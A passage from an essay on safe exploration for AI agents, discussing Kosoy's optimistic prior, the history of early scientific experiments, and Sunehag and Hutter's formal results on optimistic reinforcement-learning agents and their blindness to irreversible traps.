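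But the equation has another solution. If the agent intends to start a war, its regret is ½ in the world where war is harmful, so that world loses weight instead. The probability that war is beneficial rises to 89 per cent, which makes war the best policy. Kosoy mentioned that one might keep only Pareto-efficient solutions. That would remove the warlike solution here, whose average regret is about 0.06, compared with 0.0002 for the peaceful one. It wouldn't help with the two-button panel, where the solutions that favor A and B are equally good.

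Taylor compared the proposal to noticing that objects end up lower than expected and assuming this happens by magic, instead of having a theory of gravity. Her list of features was an attempt to explain what makes our world kind. This has a practical advantage, because an agent that relies on dissipation has reason to worry about a chain reaction, which doesn't dissipate. An agent with the optimistic prior instead gives a danger less weight the more its plans would suffer if the danger were real.

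### Early experiments and formal optimism

Kosoy's best case for optimism comes from the history of science. The people who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to learn. As far as she knew, nobody seriously worried about a physics experiment before RHIC, apart from Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Those worries arose only because physicists already knew enough to name a specific danger. If earlier experimenters had waited for proof of safety, they might never have gained that knowledge.

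However, some of those experimenters had better evidence than they realized. The Leyden jars of the 1740s stored around a joule of electrical energy, while a lightning flash releases roughly a billion joules, and lightning has struck the Earth throughout its history. Experimenters confirmed that lightning was electrical only in 1752, when they drew electricity from thunderclouds. Chemists have fewer natural precedents because they make substances that never existed before, such as CFCs. They usually start with a few grams, so most mistakes stay in the laboratory. This history supports optimism about experiments that are small or have natural precedents more than optimism about untried actions in general.

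Kosoy mentioned that Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter had tried to formalize optimism, though she wasn't convinced by their approach. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment in which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for it. After each turn, it removes every environment that contradicts what it has seen. If that includes the one it picked, it picks again in the same way from those that remain.

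Each contradiction shortens the list, so there can be only finitely many. If the chosen environment is never wrong again, the agent earns everything that environment promised, which is at least as much as it could get in the true one. On a value scale from 0 to 1, the number of turns on which the agent falls short of the best remaining value by more than $\delta$ is at most

$$|\mathcal M|\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{1-\gamma},$$

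where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of environments. With ten environments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 4,600 turns.

Uniform laws can make learning much faster. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that grows with the number of possible laws instead of the number of environments. If each of twenty parts of the world follows one of two laws specific to that part, there are forty possible laws but about a million possible environments. An observation that refutes one law rules out every environment that contains it.

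An optimistic agent would lift its left arm at once, because that might earn it more. In the room with the one-way door, it would also go through at once, because the treasure world offers the most reward. If the door led to the trap, the agent would earn nothing from then on, yet under the theorem this would count as only one bad turn, because every action afterwards is equally good. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that such agents investigate whether a policy is as good as it might be, "but not whether something is bad or very bad".

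They suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in any environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. This would keep the agent out of the trap, but also away from any treasure behind the door. At the two-button panel, the agent would rule out both buttons and then have to reconsider them.
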